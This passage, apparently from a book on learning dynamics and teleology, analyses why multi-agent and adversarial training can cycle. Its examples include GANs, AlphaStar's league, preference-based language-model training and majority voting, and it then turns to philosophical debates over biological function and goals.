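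*Video-ToC* (2026) describes a model for answering questions about videos that was also trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reward for a correct answer is larger for questions that a model often gets wrong when it answers without reasoning first.

Later stages of training can undo some of what earlier ones achieved. A model that learned to imitate long worked answers may match them less well after a stage that rewards brevity, so the imitation loss rises again. A single loss therefore describes only one stage of such training.

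If we include the stage in the state, as the earlier rule for states requires, the whole process goes in one direction, because the number of completed stages never falls. But this is true whatever the stages reward, even if the last stage rewards the opposite of the first.

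## Adversarial and multi-agent training

The traffic app's data shifted because drivers reacted to it, but only the app was being trained. Other procedures train two or more learners at once, each with its own loss. A change in one learner alters the loss landscape for the others, so there may be no single function that they all descend.

### The smallest example

Suppose one learner controls a number $x$ and changes it to lower the product $xy$, while another controls $y$ and changes it to raise the same product. If each follows its own slope,

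$$\dot x = -y, \qquad \dot y = x$$

Start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$. The second learner raises $y$, because $x$ is positive. The first then lowers $x$, because $y$ is positive, and once $x$ is negative, $y$ starts to fall. The pair goes round the origin every $2\pi$ units of time, at a constant distance from it:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2 + y^2) = -2xy + 2xy = 0$$

So $x^2 + y^2$ is a constant of motion. There is no potential, because the two cross-derivatives are $-1$ and $+1$, and the symmetry test requires them to be equal.

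In practice the learners move in steps, and the order of the steps matters. If both move at once with step size $\eta$, the squared distance from the origin grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ every time, however small $\eta$ is. If they take turns, $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$ stays constant, so they remain on an ellipse. They can also take a trial step first and use the slopes they find there, as in the harmonic games described earlier, and then the factor is $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting distance of 1:

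| How the learners update | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Both at once | 1.64 |
| In turn | between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both at once, after a trial step | 0.61 |

The losses are the same in all three rows.

A small pull towards zero also changes the outcome:

$$\dot x = -y - \varepsilon x, \qquad \dot y = x - \varepsilon y$$

Now $-(x^2 + y^2)$ rises at the rate $2\varepsilon(x^2 + y^2)$, so it is a strict Lyapunov function. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each lap brings the pair about 47% closer to the origin. The cross-derivatives are still $-1$ and $+1$, so the system has no potential under ordinary distance.

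### Splitting the Jacobian

Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, turned this observation into a training method. Let $\xi$ be the list of slopes, each learner's loss differentiated with respect to that learner's own weights. Its Jacobian always splits into a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$. In the example with the pull,

$$\begin{pmatrix} \varepsilon & 1\\ -1 & \varepsilon\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \varepsilon & 0\\ 0 & \varepsilon\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

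If $A$ is zero everywhere, the learners descend a common function. If $S$ is zero everywhere, $\tfrac12|\xi|^2$ is a constant of motion, but this case is very special because the arrows must turn or shift the whole state space rigidly.

The correction proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues adds $\lambda A^{\mathsf T}\xi$ to the slopes. In the original $xy$ game this term is $\lambda(x, y)$, so the corrected process is the one with a pull of $\varepsilon = \lambda$. Neither learner's loss contains that pull. They acknowledge that the correction can make a learner act against its own interest, and accept this if it helps training settle.

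The correction was tested on a game whose rotation is ten times as strong as its pull toward the equilibrium. Each step of plain descent multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $(1-\eta)^2 + 100\eta^2$, so it converges only if the learning rate $\eta$ is below about 0.02. Without the rotation, any learning rate below 2 would converge. Plain descent converged extremely slowly at a learning rate of 0.01 and diverged at 0.032, while the corrected version converged at both.

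A correction can also lead the learners to the wrong place. If both learners would lower their losses by moving away from the origin, a large enough $\lambda$ still pulls them toward it, so Balduzzi and colleagues add a test that chooses the sign of $\lambda$. They show that an earlier method, consensus optimisation, can take two learners with the same loss to the point where that loss is highest. The term the designers added makes some quantity fall steadily, but that quantity may be the distance to a state where both losses are highest.

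Opposed losses don't always produce rotation. In another of their examples, one learner lowers $x^2 + y^2$ by changing $x$ and the other raises it by changing $y$. Neither learner's best direction depends on what the other does, so $A$ is zero, and the pair descends $x^2 - y^2$.

### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) were the leading way to produce realistic images before diffusion models largely replaced them. A GAN has two networks. The generator makes images, and the discriminator scores each image on how fake it looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to score generated images higher than real ones, and the generator to make images that score lower.

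Engineers found GANs hard to train, and Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two weights. The real data are always the number 0, the generator always outputs $\theta$, and the discriminator gives a number $x$ the score $\psi x$. In continuous time,

$$\dot\theta = -f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi, \qquad \dot\psi = f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

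where $f'$ is positive for the usual choice of loss. This is the $xy$ game at a varying speed, and $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ never changes. Even a generator that starts at exactly 0, with a perfect output, moves away if the discriminator's slope isn't zero, because nothing flattens the slope at that moment.

One remedy penalises the discriminator for having steep scores at the real data. Here that adds $-\gamma\psi$ to $\dot\psi$, and

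$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta^2 + \psi^2) = -2\gamma\psi^2$$

The distance now falls except at instants when $\psi$ is zero, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Mescheder and colleagues prove that penalties like this make more general GANs converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium, and use them to train high-resolution image generators. They also note that the circling depends on the data. If the real and generated data are both spread smoothly over the whole space, unpenalised training converges if it starts near the equilibrium, but photographs probably occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible images.

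The behavior of larger networks is less clear. Balduzzi and colleagues trained a GAN on points from 16 clusters in a square grid. With ordinary training, the generator covered only some of the clusters and later hopped between them, whereas it learned all 16 with the correction. The hopping resembles circling, but it doesn't show that the weights ever returned to an earlier setting.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) puts a more recent GAN loss into the two-weight example and finds that it differs from the old one only by a constant, so without a penalty, training still goes round the same circles.

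### What several losses can do

Gradient descent on a single loss converges to a point where the slope is zero if the loss grows without limit far from the origin, the steps are small enough, and some mild conditions hold. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, proves that no reasonable algorithm has the same guarantee for two learners, each with its own loss. An algorithm is "reasonable" if it stops only where every learner's loss has zero slope, and if it avoids points from which every learner could lower its loss by moving in any direction.

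The proof is a game with two weights. Both losses grow without limit far away, and the only level point is a maximum for both learners. Any algorithm must then do one of four things:

- run off towards infinite loss
- settle at the maximum
- stop where there is still a slope
- keep moving forever within a bounded region

If the two learners follow their slopes in continuous time, they end up cycling. The maximum repels them, and the losses rise steeply enough farther out to keep them from escaping. A path that stays in a bounded region of the plane and has no resting point to approach must approach a closed loop, so two-loss training can have a true limit cycle. A single loss can't be built this way, because a loss that grows without limit in every direction always has a lowest point.

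Letcher constructs a second game in which a wide range of methods, including the correction from Balduzzi and colleagues and the trial-step method, keep cycling at small learning rates. But Letcher made these games for the purpose, and the paper leaves open whether GANs or other large systems behave like them.

It also cites a lemma that every smooth process is gradient descent by several learners, each on its own loss. Given any arrows $F(x)$, we can assign a learner to each variable and let its loss be $-\int F_i\,dx_i$. So requiring every learner to descend its own loss doesn't limit how the whole system can move.

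### Learning to play an equilibrium

In games with a finite list of strategies, the usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies (possibly random ones) in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Some learning rules fail to reach it even when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies follow-the-regularised-leader rules in zero-sum games. If some equilibrium uses every strategy, a certain quantity is conserved and play keeps returning close to where it started, even if the players use different rules from this family. If no equilibrium uses every strategy, that quantity falls while the players abandon the strategies that no equilibrium uses. It then levels off, with play cycling among the remaining strategies. Play settles only if the game has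 a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

Over time, each player still does nearly as well on average as it would have with the best fixed strategy. The gap per unit of time, called the player's regret, shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$ in continuous time. The players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium while their current behaviour keeps circling it.

One might hope for a better rule. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, show that in some games there is none, in a precise sense. They consider any continuous, deterministic rule that leaves the players where they are at every Nash equilibrium. Such a rule is "Nash convergent" if some continuous function $V$ of the players' strategies

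1. falls whenever they are not at an equilibrium, and
2. has the same value at any two equilibria in the same connected set of equilibria.

The theorem is that for some two-player game with three strategies per player, no rule is Nash convergent in either continuous or discrete time.

In that game the equilibria form a closed loop. If $V$ existed, the rule would eventually carry every state into a thin ring around the loop, where $V$ is low. The full state space has no holes, so we could shrink an elastic band lying along the loop to a point. Applying the rule for long enough to every stage of the shrinking would move every stage into the ring. The band would still start along the loop, because the rule doesn't move the equilibria. But a band that runs around a ring can't shrink to a point without leaving the ring, so $V$ can't exist.

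The theorem rules out a particular kind of steadily changing quantity, but it doesn't imply that the players must cycle, because some rules converge without such a quantity. Milionis and colleagues discuss a disc on which every point inside the rim moves straight up, slowing as it approaches the rim, and points on the rim stay still. Every path converges to the rim, but no suitable $V$ exists. It would have to be lower at the top of the rim than at the bottom, and condition 2 requires it to be the same all the way round.

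Their game is also unusual, because most small changes to its payoffs break up the loop of equilibria. For almost all games, a trivial rule works, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, extends the impossibility result to a less exceptional set of games if the target is every approximate equilibrium, with an allowed error of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. These results don't cover rules that use chance, and players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually land close to an equilibrium.

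The trivial rule is unsatisfying because somebody has to solve the game before the players can start learning it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that every rule that always converges has a similar defect, in that no efficient program could compute even its next step. They haven't proved this, but they do prove that a rule that converges in every game and is efficient to compute can't have an efficiently computable Lyapunov function, unless two classes of problem that computer scientists expect to differ (PPAD and CLS) are the same. So a quantity might change steadily throughout learning without any practical way to check that it had.

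### AlphaStar and the spinning top

Worst-case results don't establish how much cycling occurs in games people actually play. One test came when DeepMind trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a video game in which players build economies and armies. An agent that trains only against its current self may learn to beat its latest tactic and forget how to beat older ones, so its training can cycle.

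AlphaStar therefore trained in a league, which *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes as made up of "continually adapting strategies and counter-strategies". According to KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019), the agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to it. There were three kinds of agent:

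- main agents, which trained against all the frozen copies and themselves
- league exploiters, which trained against all the frozen copies
- main exploiters, which trained only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses

DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

The frozen copies are part of the state of the process because they affect what the agents learn next. The league never loses a copy, so it can't return to an earlier state, and the four-line argument doesn't apply to it. But like the count of completed training stages, the number of copies would rise even if the main agents were cycling through the same strategies.

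*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests why leagues work. It compares a game's strategies to a spinning top, where height is strength and width is the amount of cycling. Very weak strategies lose to nearly everything and very strong ones beat nearly everything, while those in the middle form many cycles.

Czarnecki and colleagues measured width by finding an equilibrium among all the strategies, grouping the strategies it uses into a first cluster, and repeating this with the rest. A strategy that beats all others forms a cluster of one, while rock, paper and scissors form a cluster of three. For most of their games, including small versions of Go and Hex, they generated about 1,000 agents of varying strength. For StarCraft they used 900 agents from AlphaStar's league. In all of these games the largest clusters were in the middle of the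 sequence. The StarCraft result is the weakest, as they acknowledge, because later agents had trained specifically to beat the earlier ones.

They also prove that full-size Go contains a loop of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In these strategies, each player uses its early moves to signal a number, reads its opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a table. No sensible player would do this, so we can infer little about ordinary training from the size of the loop.

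Two later studies looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles in human games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) examined over a billion online chess games and found the most cycles among players rated 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) examined over 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most cycles among strategies with average win rates of 40% to 60%.

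Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. A strategy that beats $w$ others and loses to $l$ can be in at most $w \times l$ loops of three, which is 2,500 for one with 50 wins and 50 losses but only 475 for one with 95 wins and 5 losses. Even random results would therefore produce more loops among middle-ranked strategies than at the extremes. The chess study may also undercount loops at the extremes, because it treats each band of ratings as one strategy and, where two bands never met, fills in the score that their ratings predict. Predicted scores can't form loops, and missing pairs are most likely at the extremes, where there are fewest players. The clusters are better evidence than the loops because they don't have to shrink at the top. In Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields, they keep growing as play improves.

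The learning experiments are more convincing. Czarnecki and colleagues started with a small set of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the current set on average. Small sets cycled in every real game, but above some critical size, training reached the strongest strategy in almost all of them. No size helped in a purely cyclic game, and a single strategy was enough in a purely transitive one. Sanjaya and colleagues found that a set of 50 was enough for chess.

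Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that if the set includes an entire cluster, any newcomer that beats every member of the set must belong to a higher cluster. This improvement is guaranteed only while the set covers all the styles of play at the current level.

### Language models that train against each other

Developers also train language models in pairs. One model may write prompts designed to get forbidden answers out of another, which learns to refuse. Or one copy of a model may set problems for a second copy to solve.

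Adversarial training doesn't have to cycle. Suppose there are two kinds of attack. If learning to resist one weakens the defence against the other, the attacker can keep switching between them, and the attacker and defender will behave much like the learners in the $xy$ game. If the defender can keep both defences, both kinds of attack become less successful, and the attacker gains nothing by going back to the first.

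A falling success rate against the current attacker does not show whether training is cycling, because the rate also falls during part of every cycle. Researchers who suspect cycling would have to save copies of the attacker and defender throughout training and test late defenders against early attackers. Evidence of cycling would be a late defender that fails against attacks an earlier one resisted, followed by the return of those attacks.

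### When people's preferences go round in circles

Cycles can also come from the people who judge a model's answers. Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better and train a reward model to score each answer. In the usual formula, the probability that raters prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Suppose three raters rank answers A, B and C as follows:

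| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Each rater's preferences are transitive, but two out of three raters prefer answer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers either answer in any pair.

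Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use scores. It treats training as a game between two copies of a model, in which each gives an answer and the raters' preferences decide which answer wins. The target is a Nash equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. In this example, the equilibrium is A, B and C in equal shares. Later self-play methods mostly keep this target and differ in how they estimate the win rates and update the model.

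But training may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists. If the model's probabilities follow the replicator equation, with each answer's fitness equal to its win rate against the model's current answers, the dynamics are those of rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes. The probabilities move around a closed loop, and the model's win rate against itself stays at 50%.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, and this stops the circling. Let $x_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, $\mu_i$ its probability in the reference model and $p_i$ its win rate. The fitness becomes

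$$f_i = p_i - \tau\ln\frac{x_i}{\mu_i}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\hat x$ is the equilibrium of this new game, the earlier formula for relative entropy gives

$$\frac{dD(\hat x\,\|\,x)}{dt} = -\tau\left[D(\hat x\,\|\,x) + D(x\,\|\,\hat x)\right]$$

The win rates cancel because every win for one answer is a loss for another. Relative entropy therefore falls as the process converges to the equilibrium, for any positive $\tau$ and any preferences, transitive or not. The penalty has the same effect as the small pull in the $xy$ game. As in that game, the process has a Lyapunov function, but it has no potential if the preferences form a cycle.

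Another option is to freeze the opponent. Suppose it answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Then A wins 51.7% of the time, B 45% and C 53.3%. These win rates are fixed, so training can increase the model's win rate until it ends with C. With a different frozen opponent, it might end with A or B. The quantity to increase depends on the choice of opponent, which the raters' preferences don't determine.

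### Teams with one reward

Having many learners doesn't by itself remove the rising quantity. Suppose each agent in a team changes its own weights $w_i$ to raise the same reward $R$:

$$\dot w_i = \nabla_{w_i}R \quad\text{for every agent } i$$

Together, these arrows form the gradient of $R$ with respect to all the weights, so $R$ is a potential function and the team can't cycle, however many agents it has. If some agents learn faster than others, $R$ still rises, and it is a potential function if we rescale distance to match the learning rates.

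In the $xy$ game, changing one sign in one learner's loss is enough to stop the endless circling. Both learners then raise the product, so the dynamics are $\dot x = y$ and $\dot y = x$, and $xy$ rises at the rate $x^2 + y^2$.

A potential game also doesn't require a shared reward. The prisoner's dilemma has a potential even though its players have different payoffs. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* notes that a standard learning rule converges in potential games even when the players observe only their own payoffs.

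Steps that are too long can still cause cycles, even when agents share a reward. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and share a reward for passing each other. If both move to the same side of the corridor, they block each other again, and if they keep switching sides at the same time, they never pass and the reward stays at zero. Taking turns solves this, because the first robot to move clears the way.

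Teams can also face other teams. For example, two learners can share control of $x$ while two others share control of $y$. Each pair has a common reward, which would rise steadily if the other pair stayed fixed. When both pairs learn, $x$ and $y$ circle the origin as before.

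## Goals of the parts and goals of the whole

A fox's jaws are suited to tearing rabbits apart, and a rabbit's legs are suited to escaping from foxes. In *An Alien God* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a single designer could have wanted from both, since nobody building a toaster adds one part to get electricity to the coils and another to keep it away from them. His explanation is that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Rabbit genes become more or less common among rabbits, and fox genes among foxes, and no process settles the conflict between the two species.

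Parts that oppose each other can still share a purpose. A toaster's thermostat cuts the current to its heating element, the muscles that bend an arm pull against those that straighten it, and engineers train a GAN's two networks against each other to get realistic images. In each case, something adjusts the two sides to improve a joint result. If one muscle became so strong that the arm couldn't bend, natural selection would act against it, because both muscles are passed on only if the same body reproduces. By contrast, a gene that makes a fox a better hunter spreads among foxes whatever its effect on rabbits.

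The argument holds even without a cycle. If foxes and rabbits both keep getting faster, neither species returns to an earlier state, but no single purpose explains both the chasing and the escaping.

### Voting in circles

Conflict can also produce a cycle, even when each party has a consistent aim. The majority preferences of the three raters who judged a language model's answers formed a cycle, a problem that the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785.

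The same thing can happen to a group that makes a series of decisions. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each simply wants as many as possible:

| Vote | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 | Ann and Cara |
| 2 | 0 | 45 | 55 | Ben and Cara |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ann and Ben |

Every change makes two of the three members better off, but after three votes the division of the money is back where it started. Each member wants to increase their own share, but the committee has no quantity that rises with every vote. Whoever decides when to stop voting also decides who gets the money. The members could avoid some of this cycling by looking ahead, which a population can't do.

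Cycles needn't be common. If three voters each rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) produce a cycle. Real voters also tend to agree about how the options are arranged. If they are choosing a tax rate and each prefers rates closer to their own ideal, the median voter's favourite beats every other rate, and the majority's preferences don't cycle. This resembles the earlier result that a process on a line always has a potential. Dividing coins among three people, by contrast, involves two variables, because the third share is whatever the other two leave.

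A different voting rule can prevent cycles. If voters give 2 points to their favourite option, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, the totals always produce a ranking, possibly with ties. But whether A finishes above B can depend on where voters put C. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every voting rule for three or more options has some such defect. If a rule always gives a consistent ranking, follows the voters when they all agree, and compares any two options using only the voters' rankings of those two, then there is one particular voter whose preference the rule follows whenever that voter prefers one option to another.

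Individual rankings do not always combine into a collective one. They do when, for example, a team of learners shares one reward, but learners with separate losses can end up without a collective ranking.

### Unity of purpose

Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agents. They may treat an organism as an agent, for example by describing a cactus's spines as its strategy for surviving among plant-eating animals. Or they may treat natural selection as an agent, as people do when they say that "mother nature" chooses the best traits. Okasha has doubts about treating selection as an agent, but he thinks that treating organisms as agents is often justified. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, shares these doubts because such talk has too often led people to think that selection itself has a goal. He notes that the philosopher Hannah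 Rubin defends treating selection as an agent.

For Okasha, an organism is agent-like only if it has what he calls unity of purpose. Its traits must have evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness, so that they work together rather than against each other.

Organisms don't always meet this requirement. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, stop the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria usually reach the next generation through seeds rather than pollen, so these genes can spread if the plant puts the resources it saves into seeds. Okasha thinks this male sterility can't be a goal of the plant, though biologists can treat it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

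Wilson replies that people also have conflicting motives, yet nobody denies that they are agents. If a single conflict destroyed unity of purpose, hardly any organism would have it. He therefore suggests that unity comes in degrees, which makes it harder to use as a dividing line.

Even by a lenient standard, the fox and the rabbit together have very little unity of purpose. The same is true of a population of hawks and doves, since a hawk's aggression gains it food at the doves' expense. But the hawk-dove population has a potential and settles at a stable mix. A process can therefore increase a single function even though its parts work against each other, so a rising quantity doesn't establish unity of purpose.

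### What a trait is for

A population might have no goal even if its members' traits have functions. According to the selected-effects theory, which many philosophers of biology accept, a trait's function is whatever it did in the organism's ancestors that caused selection to favour it. If cacti evolved spines because spines kept animals away, then the function of the spines is to keep animals away. On this theory, a trait can have a function without anybody having designed it.

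Supporters of the selected effect account of function claim that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. Christie, Brusse and colleagues argue in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?* that this explanation often fails when selection changes the conditions organisms face.

Zebra stripes seem to deter biting flies. If flies always prefer plain coats, striped zebras leave more offspring until every zebra has stripes, and "to deter flies" is a good explanation of the stripes. But if flies evolve to prefer whichever pattern is most common, stripes deter flies only while stripes are rare. If zebras are the flies' only hosts and both species evolve at similar speeds, the share of striped zebras can rise and fall indefinitely. Stripes then attract flies about half the time, yet under the theory their function is still to deter flies.

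Christie and colleagues' real example is the Gouldian finch of northern Australia. Red-headed finches have more testosterone and fight for nesting holes, while black-headed finches fight less and raise larger broods. There are about three black-headed birds to every red-headed one. On the selected-effects theory, the function of the extra testosterone is to defeat rivals for nesting holes. Christie and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why a quarter of the birds have it, or why the two types coexist. The explanation is that fighting becomes less beneficial as fighters become more common.

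They also imagine black-headed birds invading a population of only red-headed birds. The share of red-headed birds falls from 100% to 25% without ever rising. Selection never increases the share of birds with extra testosterone, so the trait has no function by the definition that Christie and colleagues use, although the population ends up exactly as in the previous example.

### Best responses

Okasha (2022), in *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, defends the theory for populations that settle down. He first extends the idea of adaptation. When fitness depends on what others do, he counts a trait as an adaptation if it is a best response, meaning that no available alternative would give its bearer higher fitness in the population as it is. Let $w(y, x)$ be the fitness of an individual with strategy $y$ in a population where everyone else uses $x$. A strategy $x^*$ is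 a best response to itself if

$$w(y, x^*) \le w(x^*, x^*) \qquad\text{for every available } y$$

The condition extends to populations with several types. In the earlier hawk-dove game, the stable mix is half hawks and half doves. Both types then have an average payoff of 0.5, so no animal would do better as the other type. With 60% hawks, a hawk averages 0.2 and a dove 0.4, so the hawks aren't making a best response.

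Okasha concludes that hawks and doves both have functions at the stable mix, and so do the two kinds of finch. He accepts that a trait's function only partly explains it, but points out that this is true even when selection is simple. Biologists need to be able to work out a trait's function from its history, but they don't need to be able to do the reverse. For the finches that black-headed birds invaded, he replies that keeping a trait in a population also counts as selection for it. If red-headed birds stopped winning nesting holes, selection would soon remove them.

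Garson, another defender of the theory, gives the example of the ruff, a wading bird with three kinds of male. Only about 1% of males mimic females, but he argues that their unusual features still have functions.

In *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, Dewey thinks these replies leave open why only a trait's helpful effects should count as its functions. If stripes sometimes deter flies and sometimes attract them, both effects help explain how many zebras have stripes. Supporters of the theory can't answer that only helpful effects look like functions, because that assumes which effects qualify, and the theory was supposed to explain functions. The objection is stronger for traits that keep gaining and losing their advantage than for the finches, whose success in winning nesting holes always helps to maintain the trait.

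A population can also settle in a state where its members aren't making best responses. Okasha mentions models in which selection drives a population to a trait value where individual fitness is at a minimum. Suppose most seeds are medium-sized, so selection favours medium beaks. Once nearly all the birds have medium beaks, they may compete so heavily for medium seeds that a bird with a slightly larger or smaller beak would do better. If the average beak size keeps returning to medium after disturbances, the population passes the tests of persistence and plasticity. If the change in the average depends only on its current value, the process also has a potential function. But nearly every bird would do better with a slightly different beak, and Okasha would say that medium beaks have no function in this case.

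How signalling evolves depends heavily on whether the parts share an interest. Okasha describes a simple model in which a sender sees which of two situations has arisen and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both get a payoff of 1 if the action suits the situation. Since their payoffs are always equal, the game has a potential. If the two situations are equally likely, a reliable code always evolves. With three or more situations, the population can get stuck using one signal for several of them. Christie and colleagues note that signals and responses can fluctuate permanently when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict.

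### Do the lizards' strategies have functions?

Okasha thinks the selected-effects theory fails for populations that cycle, such as those of the side-blotched lizard. Under the theory, the orange males' aggression has a function because it won them territories with many females when orange males were spreading. But when orange males are declining, their strategy is a disadvantage, and selection is acting against some of the effects that explain their current numbers. Requiring a trait to be useful now wouldn't help much, because its function would then appear and disappear as the population cycled. He concludes that none of the lizard's three strategies has a function.

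He goes too far in saying that at any time most of the lizards use a declining strategy that isn't a best response. In his version of rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 2, a tie 1 and a loss 0, and rock gains whenever scissors outnumber paper. With 60% rock, 5% paper and 35% scissors, rock is both the most common strategy and the best response. However, the members of a cycling population are never all making best responses at once.

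A bigger problem is that these payoffs were chosen so that the population moves in closed loops. In a footnote, Okasha allows the payoff for a tie to be any number $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. Subtracting $\alpha$ from every payoff doesn't affect the arrows, and it makes a win worth $2 - \alpha$ and a loss cost $\alpha$. By the earlier result for rock-paper-scissors, the population spirals in to the even mix if $\alpha$ is less than 1. Near that mix, one lap has these effects:

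| Payoff for a tie | Distance from the even mix after one lap |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% of what it was |
| 0.99 | 96% |
| 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.01 | 104% |

The last three populations look almost the same over a cycle or two. But at 0.99 the population eventually settles at a mix where everyone is making a best response. On Okasha's account, the strategies therefore have functions at 0.99 but not at 1.00 or 1.01. It seems odd for whether a male's behaviour has a function to depend on such a small difference, when the males do the same things and each strategy succeeds for the same reasons. Okasha could reply that many distinctions have borderline cases, but this one might be easier to accept if having a function were a matter of degree.

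According to the field estimates, the lizard population would settle at a stable mix of all three colours if weather didn't disturb it. At that mix, orange, blue and yellow males would be equally fit, so each would be making a best response. By Okasha's own standard, their strategies would have functions. Orange males' aggression would be for winning territories with many females, blue males' guarding would be for keeping rivals away from their mates, and yellow males' mimicry would be for mating unnoticed on other males' territories. If yellow males lost their resemblance to females, selection would presumably reduce their numbers.

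Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, ties functions to outcomes that natural selection has systematically stabilised. This view also favours attributing functions to the lizards' strategies, because selection pushes the population back towards the mix. If the population followed a closed loop instead, selection would not correct any disturbance.

The weather complicates this conclusion, because the lizards are rarely at their equilibrium mix of colours. Okasha can't require a population to be exactly at equilibrium, since chance alone would keep the finches from meeting that requirement. He could instead require only that the population tend towards equilibrium. But the lizards' equilibrium shifts from year to year and often leaves out one colour. If functions depended on each year's equilibrium, they would appear and disappear with the weather, which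 is much like the result he wanted to avoid.

It makes more sense to look at how each colour does over many years. Christie and colleagues give a useful example. Suppose good and bad years are equally common. A variable type of organism multiplies by 1 in a good year and by 0.5 in a bad one, while a steady type multiplies by 0.71 every year. The variable type has the higher average, 0.75, but over one good year and one bad year it multiplies by 0.5, while the steady type multiplies by about 0.504, so the steady type gradually takes over. A colour's survival likewise depends on its losses in bad years as well as its gains in good ones. Naming its function leaves out half of that explanation, though on Okasha's view a function only has to be part of it.

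The genetic findings of 2026 raise another difficulty. If males with the same genes can become either blue or yellow, a yellow male may have had no yellow ancestors, but the selected-effects theory usually bases a trait's function on what the trait did in the individual's own ancestors. Okasha discusses a similar case in *Daphnia*, a small crustacean whose young grow teeth on their necks if they detect chemicals from predators. A young *Daphnia* can have neck-teeth even if none of its direct ancestors did. He proposes counting what the trait did anywhere in the ancestral population, which would cover the yellow males too.

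Even if the strategies have functions, those functions conflict. Yellow males' mimicry works by undermining orange males' control of their territories, and blue males' guarding works by defeating the mimicry. A stable mix of strategies would give each male's behaviour a purpose without giving the population a shared one, just as a fox and a rabbit could each be perfectly adapted without sharing a goal.

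## Whether a rising quantity is necessary or sufficient for a goal

Foxes and rabbits lack a shared purpose whether or not their numbers cycle, so conflict is one reason to deny that a population has a goal. Whether cycling is another reason is a separate question. A night watchman seems to have a goal although he keeps returning to the same places. A heart that recovers its rhythm, a thermostat that overshoots and a missile chasing a plane that flies in circles also seem to have goals. People who think a goal requires a rising quantity can usually find such a quantity in these cases by describing the state or the goal differently, but the new description often has a drawback.

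### Repeating processes that seem to have goals

A healthy heart that skips a beat soon returns to its regular rhythm. A very simple model tracks the strength of the beat, $r$, and an angle, $\theta$, for how far through the beat the heart is:

$$\dot r = r(1-r^2), \qquad \dot\theta = 2\pi$$

Weak beats get stronger and strong ones weaker until their strength $r$ is 1, and each beat takes one unit of time. The quantity $V = -(r-1)^2$ measures how close the heart is to its regular beat. It rises at the rate $2r(r+1)(r-1)^2$, which is positive unless the heart has stopped or is already beating regularly.

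So $V$ rises after a disturbance but stays level during every normal beat. Anyone who relies on it has to give up the premise that a process with a goal keeps moving to higher-ranking states, and can say only that the process moves up when it is off course and never moves down. $V$ also does not depend on timing. If a shock moves the heart forward by a quarter of a beat, every later beat comes a quarter of a beat early, and nothing in the model corrects this.

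A guard may care about timing. Suppose he stops for ten minutes to fix a lock. If he then hurries until he is back on schedule, the quantity that rises is his closeness to where he should be at that time, so his state must include the time of night. If he carries on ten minutes late, only his distance from the route matters. Both kinds of guard walk the same round when nothing disturbs them, so we can't tell which goal a guard has by watching an undisturbed round. Distance from the route can also be the wrong measure, because a guard who leaves it to investigate a noise is doing exactly what his employer wants.

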